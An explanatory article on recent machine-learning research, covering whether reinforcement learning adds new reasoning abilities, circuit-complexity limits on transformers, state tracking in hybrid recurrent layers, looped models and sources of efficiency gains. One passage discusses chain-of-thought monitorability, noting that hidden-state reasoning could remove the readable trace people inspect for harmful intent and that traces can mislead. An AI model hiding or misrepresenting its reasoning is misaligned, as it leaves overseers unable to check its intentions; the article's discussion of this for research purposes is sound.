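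*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, tests the claim in detail. Wu and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model, using up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics, and counted the problems that only one of the two solved. The second version of the ProRL model, with 1.5 billion weights, gained 48 problems and lost 175, while both models solved 2,388. Across six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, newly solved problems made up at most 2 per cent of the problems the trained models solved.

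In every model tested, losses outnumbered gains, though sometimes only narrowly. One 14-billion-weight model had 16 gains and 23 losses, and 39 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The ProRL figures are far too uneven to be due to chance.

On some puzzles, the starting model can match the first ProRL model's score if it is given enough attempts. On hard graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, ProRL solved 96 per cent of puzzles at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12 per cent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. In a version with 20 points, ProRL solved 88 per cent at the first attempt and the starting model solved none. The starting model reached 90 per cent with 4,096 attempts, so its initial score of zero did not mean it lacked the ability. The clearest exception was boxnet,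 a planning task, where ProRL still led by 49 to 35 per cent after 16,384 attempts.

Wu and colleagues cleaned up the format of the answers before scoring them, because the starting model often wrote correct answers in a form that the checker rejected. ProRL had been trained on this kind of puzzle and had learned the expected form. Without the cleanup, learning the format would have been counted as learning to solve the puzzle.

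The starting model probably matters as well. ProRL began from a small model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That model was not strictly a base model, and it probably already had many of the abilities that reinforcement learning might have added.

### Abilities lost in training

Ideal reweighting would not lower pass@k, the chance of success within k attempts, although people often cite a falling pass@k as proof that reinforcement learning only reweights. Wu and colleagues prove that the formula above multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is never below one, so pass@k can't fall for any k. If a trained model can no longer solve a problem that its base model could, the training has done something other than this reweighting.

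The formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that helps with one question can hurt another. The update also depends on which answers the model happened to sample, so a rare correct solution is seldom reinforced. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* that training maximises the average reward, so it can make a model worse at a few problems if the gain on others is larger. In their experiments, Llama and Gemma models improved greatly at skills they were weak at but visibly lost some they had mastered, while Qwen models lost much less.

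Lack of variety only partly explains why trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts. Trained models give more uniform answers, and Yue and colleagues tried to undo this by sampling their trained model at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. The number of problems solved with many attempts rose slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small penalty for diverging from the base model, with β at 0.001, left the single-attempt score about the same but made the score at 128 attempts much lower. In the formula, a penalty this weak allows a correct answer's odds to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it was unlikely to keep the model close to the base model.

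Models can also be trained on mathematics without these losses. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 41 per cent at the first attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36. With 256 attempts, reinforcement learning reached 55 per cent, below the starting model's 63, while supervised fine-tuning reached 67.

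### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning only reweights existing abilities, sampling differently from the base model should give the same gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a way to do this, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales, favouring answers that are already likely under the base model. The method uses no training and no checker, and Karan and Du reported single-attempt results on a par with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

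Sharpening complete answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately, as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains. For example, an answer might open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely continuations. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. With α at 4, sharpening the first token alone selects the first opening 84 per cent of the time. Sharpening complete answers selects the second opening more than 99 per cent of the time, because its single answer has a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.06 for each of the other ten.

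There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and tends to keep the more likely version. This is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a method that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

Power sampling did much less well in a later test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three base models and compared it with the researchers' own reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, power sampling achieved only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems it gave no consistent benefit. The smaller Qwen model scored 9.6 per cent on AIME 2024 with power sampling, 10.0 with ordinary sampling and 23.1 after reinforcement learning. With power sampling, more answers fell into repetition or ended without a result. The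 researchers capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and a longer limit might have helped, but the cap was the same for every method. These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning only favours what the base model already finds likely.

They then measured how much the trained model has to contribute. Both models process the unfinished answer, and the base model generates the next token. If the two models rank different tokens as most likely, the trained model's top choice is used instead. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone solved 10.0 per cent at the first attempt, the trained model 19.3 per cent and the combination 18.4 per cent. The combination recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training, with the trained model supplying about 4 per cent of the tokens.

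Some of this comes from the opening word. The trained model nearly always starts with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2 per cent. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking a step, but forcing the base model to write it at likely places lowered its score to 4.5 per cent. Using the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7 per cent.

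The base model can therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but it chooses badly at a few points. This is close to what Yue and colleagues proposed, since it requires no new kind of reasoning. But knowing which choice to make at those points nearly doubled the score, and tests without the trained model recovered at most about a third of the gain.

The combination also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems with 256 attempts, against 61.6 for the base model and 61.4 for the trained one. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. If the lead over the base model holds up, the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@k suggests, and the loss of variety masks some of what it learned. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created solutions the base model could never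 reach.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at various points and checked whether its answer changed. After reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, the reasoning mattered less to the answer on 19 of them. On the puzzles where it came to matter very little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The model seems to have become better at working out the answers to those puzzles before writing anything, which is hard to describe as choosing better among existing solutions.

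### Combining skills into longer chains

The best argument for new abilities is that a moderate improvement at each step of a task can make a model much more likely to complete the whole task. Wang and colleagues point out that if a task has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it completes the task only 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate at each step to 70 per cent, the model completes the task 17 per cent of the time.

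They tested this with four invented systems of algebra, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, the model adds two three-letter states letter by letter, counting A as 0 and wrapping from Z back to A, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The models trained only on single operations and were then tested on chains of two to five. A base model had failed some tasks in all 128 attempts. After training, the success rate reached at least 12.5 per cent on 22.6 per cent of these tasks, and averaged about 60 per cent on the tasks that reached that threshold. The success rate on a chain was closely related to the product of the success rates on its steps.

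The five-step case alone doesn't show a new ability. Wang and colleagues say it does, because they hold that a model that fails after exhaustive sampling lacks the ability, but 128 samples are not exhaustive. In their own example, a model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success per sample would find the answer in 128 samples about 27 per cent of the time, and in 1,024 samples about 92 per cent of the time. With the sampling budgets that Wu and colleagues used, that model would count as already able to do the task.

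On a twenty-step task, a base model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts, which is more than any sampling budget will cover. At 70 per cent per step, the trained model succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would find an answer 56 per cent of the time. Training made each step only 2.3 times likelier to succeed, but it made the whole chain 23 million times likelier. A strict reader can still call this reweighting, since the base model's probability of success was above zero, but in practice only the trained model can do the task with enough tries.

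This is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues stopped at five steps, and real steps are not independent. A model may notice an early mistake and correct it, or one mistake may ruin everything after it. But the experiment shows how training can improve performance on tasks for which the base model never earns a reward. The rewards came from short tasks that the models sometimes got right, and what they learned carried over to longer ones. The formula for ideal reweighting does not cover this transfer, because it applies to one question at a time and does not describe the effect of training on questions outside the training set.

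Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model the new skill of combining functions it already knows. A model that can compute f and g separately learns to apply one to the result of the other. Wang and colleagues cite this related claim as support, but their own explanation is more modest. They attribute most of what they observed to better single steps.

### Problems the model never solves

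That leaves problems on which every sample fails and no easier version leads up to the answer. Cai and colleagues sampled each problem 256 times to find the limit of what a model could solve. For each round of training, they picked 20 problems near that limit, half of them just beyond it, and had a teacher model write solutions. They trained the student model to imitate these solutions, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than in the starting models, whereas reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5 points.

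So a small amount of outside help can let a model train on problems it couldn't otherwise solve. This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do this alone, because the solutions came from another model. Cai and colleagues also cite recent controlled studies for the view that reinforcement learning should target problems at the edge of a model's competence, which are hard but which it sometimes solves. That would help explain why results vary so much between experiments. Training can add little new if the base model already solves nearly every problem in a test given enough attempts, and it has no reward to learn from if the model solves none.

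Larger models or more training might also give different results. None of the models in these experiments has more than 32 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues' own runs used only 2,000 problems. When they sampled 32 answers per problem instead of eight during training, the trained model's coverage improved, though the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much more training would reverse that. Most of the tests also used questions that a model can answer in a single response, since sampling thousands of answers to a long task takes a lot of compute. If the arithmetic of long chains is roughly right, such tests should show the least sign of reinforcement learning adding new abilities.

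## What a transformer cannot compute in one pass, and what overcomes it

A model that has to answer immediately gets a single pass through its layers, which is too few consecutive steps for some tasks, however much it trains. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can work through a long task one step at a time.

### Following objects as they are swapped

Five balls, A to E, sit in order in places 1 to 5, and a reader must work out where they end up after a list of swaps. Swapping places 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping 3 and 5 then gives C B E D A, and swapping 2 and 4 gives C D E B A, so ball A ends in place 5. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, A ends in place 3, so the reader has to apply the swaps in sequence.

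Researchers call this state tracking. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that the same problem arises when a program reassigns its variables or characters in a story trade coins. It also arises in chess if each move is written only as a starting and a finishing square, because the reader then has to know which piece was on the starting square.

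Attention collects information from all the swaps at once, but it does so with a weighted sum, which is a poor way to apply updates whose order matters. Applying one swap per layer would take a thousand layers for a thousand swaps. Merging neighbours is more efficient, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. One round can turn 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, the next can turn those into 250, and after ten rounds only one remains. A million swaps take 20 rounds. A network with a fixed number of layers still fails beyond some length, though by this arithmetic a deep one could handle long sequences before reaching that limit.

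Some state tracking is easier. If each instruction either flips a light switch or leaves it alone, the order makes no difference, and a model only has to compute whether the number of flips is odd or even.

### Circuits of fixed depth

To prove that a transformer cannot do something, researchers compare it with circuits of simple logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits are a better comparison than the older ones, grammars and step-by-step machines, because a transformer, like a circuit, works in parallel in a fixed number of stages.

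Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits with the following properties can solve it:

- The number of stages stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.
- The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, or check whether at least k of their inputs are 1.

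TC⁰ therefore contains the problems that a very large number of processors could solve together in a constant amount of time. A transformer fits this description because it has a fixed number of layers. The main operation in each layer that involves the whole text is adding many numbers, which gates that count their inputs can do in a constant number of stages. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

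The five-ball problem is in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The number of merging rounds described above grows at the same rate. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-ball problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so a TC⁰ method for solving it would give one for every other problem in the class. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer can correctly track the balls through lists of every length in one pass.

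Nearly all specialists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal note that nobody has even proved that at least one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. The proof that transformers cannot track state therefore depends on the unproved assumption that the two classes differ.

Stricter assumptions about arithmetic remove the condition but change the result. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if a transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits and are rounded after every addition, as on real chips, one pass stays within AC⁰. This is the class left when the counting gates are removed. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, so such a transformer eventually fails even on the light switch.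 Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that small choices in the formal model can change its power considerably. Parity is an example, since other researchers have built idealised transformers that compute it.

The theorems also concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve short cases of a hard problem. Experiments suggest that trained models fail before these theoretical limits force them to. When Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects without writing out intermediate steps, accuracy was mostly around 20 per cent, the level expected from guessing. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn such a task either, but a traditional one-layer recurrent network did.

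Merrill and Sabharwal argue that the parallel processing that makes transformers quick to train also keeps them within TC⁰. They suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, however large it gets. They also say the restriction might help by steering models towards solutions they can learn, but they had no evidence for this.

### Writing out the steps

Chain of thought gets around the limit without changing the architecture. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass can build on it. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can run up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. In the ball task, it can write down the order after each swap, so each pass has to apply only one swap.

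Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can imitate a circuit one gate at a time. At each step, attention fetches the values of the two inputs to the next gate, the small network in the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can therefore compute anything a circuit of T gates can.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of intermediate steps it writes. In the table, n is the length of the input, and the middle column ignores constant factors.

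| Written steps | When n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Hardly more, and no practical example is known |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the ball task |
| Any fixed power of n | 1 million for n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

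The results for n or more steps assume an idealised form of attention and slightly modified normalisation of the vectors between layers. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

The benefit of written tokens comes from their content. In an experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. A dot carries no intermediate result back to the input. Blank tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but a transformer with any polynomial number of them remains within TC⁰.

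Written steps might instead help because they give the model more examples to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training some transformers to predict every intermediate result without feeding those results back in. These models still did badly on the five-object task, and only models that could read their own earlier steps solved it. But the researchers wrote the steps used in training themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would discover the right steps on its own.

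So the limits of a single pass don't apply to a model that reasons in writing, but that reasoning can take a lot of computation. Under the usual assumptions, a transformer cannot decide in one pass whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. Merrill and Sabharwal's method takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of input tokens. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million written tokens, enough to fill Claude Opus 5.5's context window. Each new token also has to attend to all the earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely intractable in practice.

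A transformer also cannot write notes while it reads during pretraining. It gets one pass to predict each token of a text. If the text is a program whose next line depends on fifty reassigned variables, the model has to approximate whatever it could have learned from following the program exactly.

### Recurrent layers that swap

Classical recurrent networks can track state easily because they update a stored state with every token, but this also makes them slow to train. Linear recurrent layers avoid this problem by restricting each update to multiplying the old state by a matrix and adding a new term. A chip can merge neighbouring matrices in pairs, as with the swaps, so it can process a long text in few rounds.

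Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a layer of this kind called Gated DeltaNet. Its state S is a matrix that works like a small lookup table, and each token updates it as follows:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ

The layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q from each token, as attention does. The key has length 1, I is the identity matrix, y is the output, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. The last term in the first line stores the new value under its key, α makes the old contents fade, and β controls what happens to anything already stored in the key's direction.

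In the original Gated DeltaNet, the factor 2 was missing. With β near 1, the layer then erased the old entry before writing the new one. The factor 2 comes from *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), and with it the layer goes past erasing and reverses the entry's sign. Consider a state with two columns and the key k = (1, −1)/√2. Then

kkᵀ = ½ [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

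and as β approaches 1,

I − 2βkkᵀ → [[1, 0], [0, 1]] − [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

Multiplying a row (a, b) by this matrix gives (b, a), so the layer swaps the two items. Without the factor 2, the matrix would be ½ [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which turns (a, b) into two copies of their average, and no later step could recover which item was where.

The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it scales the vectors that it maps to multiples of themselves. The swap matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, because exchanging the items keeps their sum and reverses the sign of their difference. The averaging matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, because it keeps the sum and sets the difference to zero. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives the eigenvalues for the general case. Without the factor 2, all but one are 1 and the last is 1 − β, which can never be negative. With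 the factor 2, the last is 1 − 2β.

The swap becomes exact only in the limit as β approaches 1. With β at 0.9, each swap shrinks the difference between the items to 80 per cent of its previous size, and after 20 swaps about 1 per cent of the original difference is left. With β at 0.999, about 13 per cent is left after 1,000 swaps. A model that has to follow long lists must therefore learn to push β extremely close to 1.

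To swap two of the five balls, the layer needs a key with 1/√2 at one ball's place, −1/√2 at the other's and zeros elsewhere, and it stores nothing new. *DeltaProduct* (2025) notes that a single layer can handle any task in which each token exchanges at most two items. Tokens that stand for larger rearrangements require several layers.

Older linear recurrent layers cannot do this, despite having a state. Plain linear attention only adds vₜkₜᵀ to its state, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, multiplies each entry of its state by a separate number, so entries can fade at different rates, but none can move into another's place. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4 stay within TC⁰, like transformers, and concluded that their "state" is an illusion for hard state tracking. Allowing negative factors in Mamba would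 let an entry change sign, which is enough to track a light switch, but still would not exchange two entries. The Mamba variant that allowed negative factors also predicted code and mathematics less well than the ordinary one.

Several well-known hybrid models also lack the swap. Merrill, Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues. In their own tests on short programs, a recurrent model with the factor 2 tracked variables almost perfectly through up to 128 updates. Without the factor, accuracy at 128 updates was 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five values.

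Harder versions of the task remain difficult to learn. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained models on sequences of 128 rearrangements and tested them on 512. A Gated DeltaNet with the wider range scored between 1.3 and 45 per cent across the benchmark, and every model had low accuracy on arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. Even when a layer can provably represent a swap, training may not produce one that stays accurate over several hundred repetitions.

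### What a fixed-size state forgets

Recurrent layers are fast because their memory does not grow with the text, but this limits how much they can remember. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, while a string of n random bits can take 2ⁿ. If n is larger than b, at least two different strings leave the layer in the same state, and it cannot repeat both correctly. Samy Jelassi and colleagues made this argument about copying in 2024 and confirmed in experiments that transformers copy better. Attention avoids the problem by storing keys and values for every token. With the dimensions of Olmo 3 and a text of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer stores 512 mebibytes, while the Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one.

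Predicting ordinary text often requires exact recall, for instance of an unusual surname or a variable's name from earlier in a file. Simran Arora and colleagues attributed most of the gap in loss between linear recurrent models and transformers to the recurrent models' poorer recall. The *Olmo Hybrid* tests also show this weakness. When the recurrent model had to look up one entry in a list of bits, it was right 83 per cent of the time with 64 entries and 68 per cent with 128, where guessing gives 50. A practical state has room for far more than 128 bits, so the model had probably failed to learn to store them separately rather than run out of space.

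The two kinds of layer have opposite weaknesses, which is the main theoretical argument for hybrid models. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, gives a clean demonstration. The model reads n bits and then a position j. It has to report bit j if the string contains an even number of ones, and the opposite of bit j if the number is odd. Steifer proved the following for models whose stored numbers have a fixed number of bits:

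- A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers needs no written steps. The recurrent layer keeps track of odd and even while attention looks up the bit.
- A model with only attention must write a number of tokens that grows at least as some power of the input's length.
- A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs at least n − 1 bits of state. With less, it fails even if it may write as much as it likes, because the question comes after the string and the model can no longer see what it did not store.

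Unlike the results about the five balls, these don't depend on an unproved conjecture. Steifer's construction uses the kind of layer found in Qwen3-Next, without negative eigenvalues, and works by presenting every bit twice. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a task in which the model swaps pointers into a list and then looks up an entry. Their theorem assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but they also trained models on the task. The hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed almost perfect at every length tested, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model both got worse.

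Hybrids also have limits. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) considers questions that need two lookups, such as where somebody's father was born. It proves that to answer such questions from a table, a single hybrid block (one attention layer with recurrent layers around it) must grow at least with the square root of the number of entries. A table of a million people would need a size on the order of 1,000. Real models stack many blocks, and any model could write down the father's name before looking up his birthplace, so the theorem is mostly about how much each attention layer can do. The paper also presents a design that lets later layers follow a chain of lookups through the stored keys and values. In small experiments, it learned chains of up to four lookups.

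None of this shows that hybrids are better at ordinary language. Whether *Olmo Hybrid* learned more than a transformer from the same text is a separate empirical question.

### Running the same layers again

A model can also get more consecutive steps by passing its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Researchers call such a model looped or recursive, and they call its hidden computation latent reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when that number is only logarithmic in the input length. This is plausible because ten loops can update all 1,000 positions ten times, which is enough to combine 1,000 swaps in rounds of merging, while ten written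 tokens add only ten small pieces of information.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, brought the idea wide attention. It combines a fast recurrent module with a slow one, loosely following ideas about the brain. It has 27 million weights, very few for a reasoning model, yet it did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

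ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, then removed parts of the system to see which produced its score. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its whole answer, mattered much more, especially during training. The model also kept most of its score when trained on just the example pairs of the test puzzles, so little of its performance came from knowledge transferred from other puzzles. In that respect the approach resembled test-time training, in which a model updates its weights for the problem it is solving.

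Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights, and it scored higher than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on the same puzzles. The two results are evidence for repeated computation and against the brain-like hierarchy, so they don't support new architectures in general. Both models were also trained separately for each kind of puzzle, and neither could hold a conversation or write a program.

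Companies are still pursuing the approach. In August 2026, the AI company Pathway described BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million weights that reasons without words. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Pathway's researchers put its running costs on ARC-AGI puzzles at up to 11 times less than those of a leading OpenAI model. The comparison is the developer's own and covers only one family of puzzles, so it is weak evidence of how such a model would do on the wide range of work language models now handle.

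### Readable and hidden reasoning

In an interview, *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, said that putting thoughts into words is not the best way to reason and that chain of thought is essentially glued on top of the transformer. The theory partly supports her on efficiency, since a written token carries less information than the vectors inside a model.

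When a task needs more consecutive steps than a transformer's layers provide, the model has to put some of its working into text. This channel is narrow, but a person or another program can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and about 40 co-authors from AI companies and research institutes argued that people can inspect written reasoning for signs that a model intends harm. They warned that models that reason in hidden states could remove this written trace, and asked developers to consider this when choosing an architecture.

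A written trace is an imperfect record of a model's reasoning even now. In Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the trace often had less effect on the answer after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the theorems, because a model only has to write down what it cannot compute in one pass, and a large model can compute a good deal in one pass. The trace can also be misleading about the reasoning it does cover.

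Hidden reasoning would still be a bigger change, and it would not require a fully looped model. In Steifer's task, adding one recurrent layer means the model no longer has to write any tokens, where it previously needed a growing number. Dropping those tokens saves computation but also removes text that people could read. It is unknown how much of this carries over to tasks that people would want to monitor, since nobody has shown that plans or intentions behave like parity.

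## How much architecture has contributed to efficiency

A hybrid model can follow swaps that a transformer can't, but most text contains few such puzzles. Researchers measure a new architecture's general usefulness by how much computing power it saves during training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss. If an established method needs C operations and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C), so a gain of 2 means that half the computation is enough. "Method" here covers everything except the amount of computation, including the architecture, the rule for adjusting the weights and the balance between model size and data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function because it can change with C.

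Scaling laws show when it changes. The part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of the computation. If the old method's loss follows a₁C^(−α₁) and the new one's follows a₂C^(−α₂), setting the two equal and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the two methods have equal exponents, the gain is the same at every C, and one small experiment can measure it. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with scale, and a small experiment would badly underestimate it. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, the older recurrent network, and 0.093 for the transformer. With those exponents, the transformer's gain is proportional to C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies it by about 1.9.

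### The transformer's share of past progress

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law that includes a term for the year. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the nine years to 2023, that trend amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Computing budgets grew about a millionfold over the same period.

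The transformer's own gain is estimated at a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, out of a total gain of 22,000. Because gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, and log 7.2 is about a fifth of log 22,000. On this estimate, most of the progress came from many other improvements.

However, Ho and colleagues' formula gave the transformer the same percentage reduction in loss at every scale, so it could barely account for a gain that grows with scale. They warned that some innovations might help only large models, and that their data did not directly show a 22,000-fold gain.

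Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Normalising the vectors before each layer instead of after it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser improved it by a factor of 1.67, a better way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

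Together these changes improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. Reverting four of them at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Reverting a single change makes that change look more important than it is, because the older part doesn't fit the newer parts around it.

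Multiplying the gains from the separate changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from making all the changes together was 7.9. Including generous published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and one further change to the layers brought the combined gain to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened with scale, though. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the part that no model can remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The ratio grew because the remaining loss fell more slowly with computation for the LSTM, with an exponent of 0.067 compared with 0.093 for the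 modern transformer. Reverting four components of the transformer to their earlier versions only lowered its exponent to 0.089, so those changes reduced the computation needed by a roughly constant factor across the scales tested.

Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, by logarithm |
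|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row covers a change in how developers divide computing power between model size and training data, not a change in architecture. Kaplan and colleagues' early scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model should instead be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much data. This rule is named after Chinchilla, the smaller model they trained on more data. The first two rows make up 88 per cent of the total, but the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent.

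The 7.9 and the 29 are measurements, but these larger figures are extrapolations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to hold over another factor of roughly 65,000. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Making the same change another way gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. They also note that few people have studied how to tune LSTMs at scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, they trained on stretches of only 128 tokens, which left little room for attention's advantage over long distances to show. The evidence that the gap grows is much stronger than the evidence for 3,360.

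If the transformer's advantage does grow with computation, the history doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, all progress in methods improved efficiency by only about a factor of 20. The transformer's advantage reached a factor of hundreds because developers kept increasing the computation, and the increase helped as much as it did because they had the transformer.

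A large gain over the LSTM is also weak evidence about the current pace of progress. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these models have a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer. Under that assumption, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

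### Smaller gains since 2017

For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest recipe improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 over the oldest, and the newest data improved it by a factor of 12. The recipe includes the optimiser and other settings as well as the architecture, so six years of published architectural changes contributed less than a factor of 3.7.

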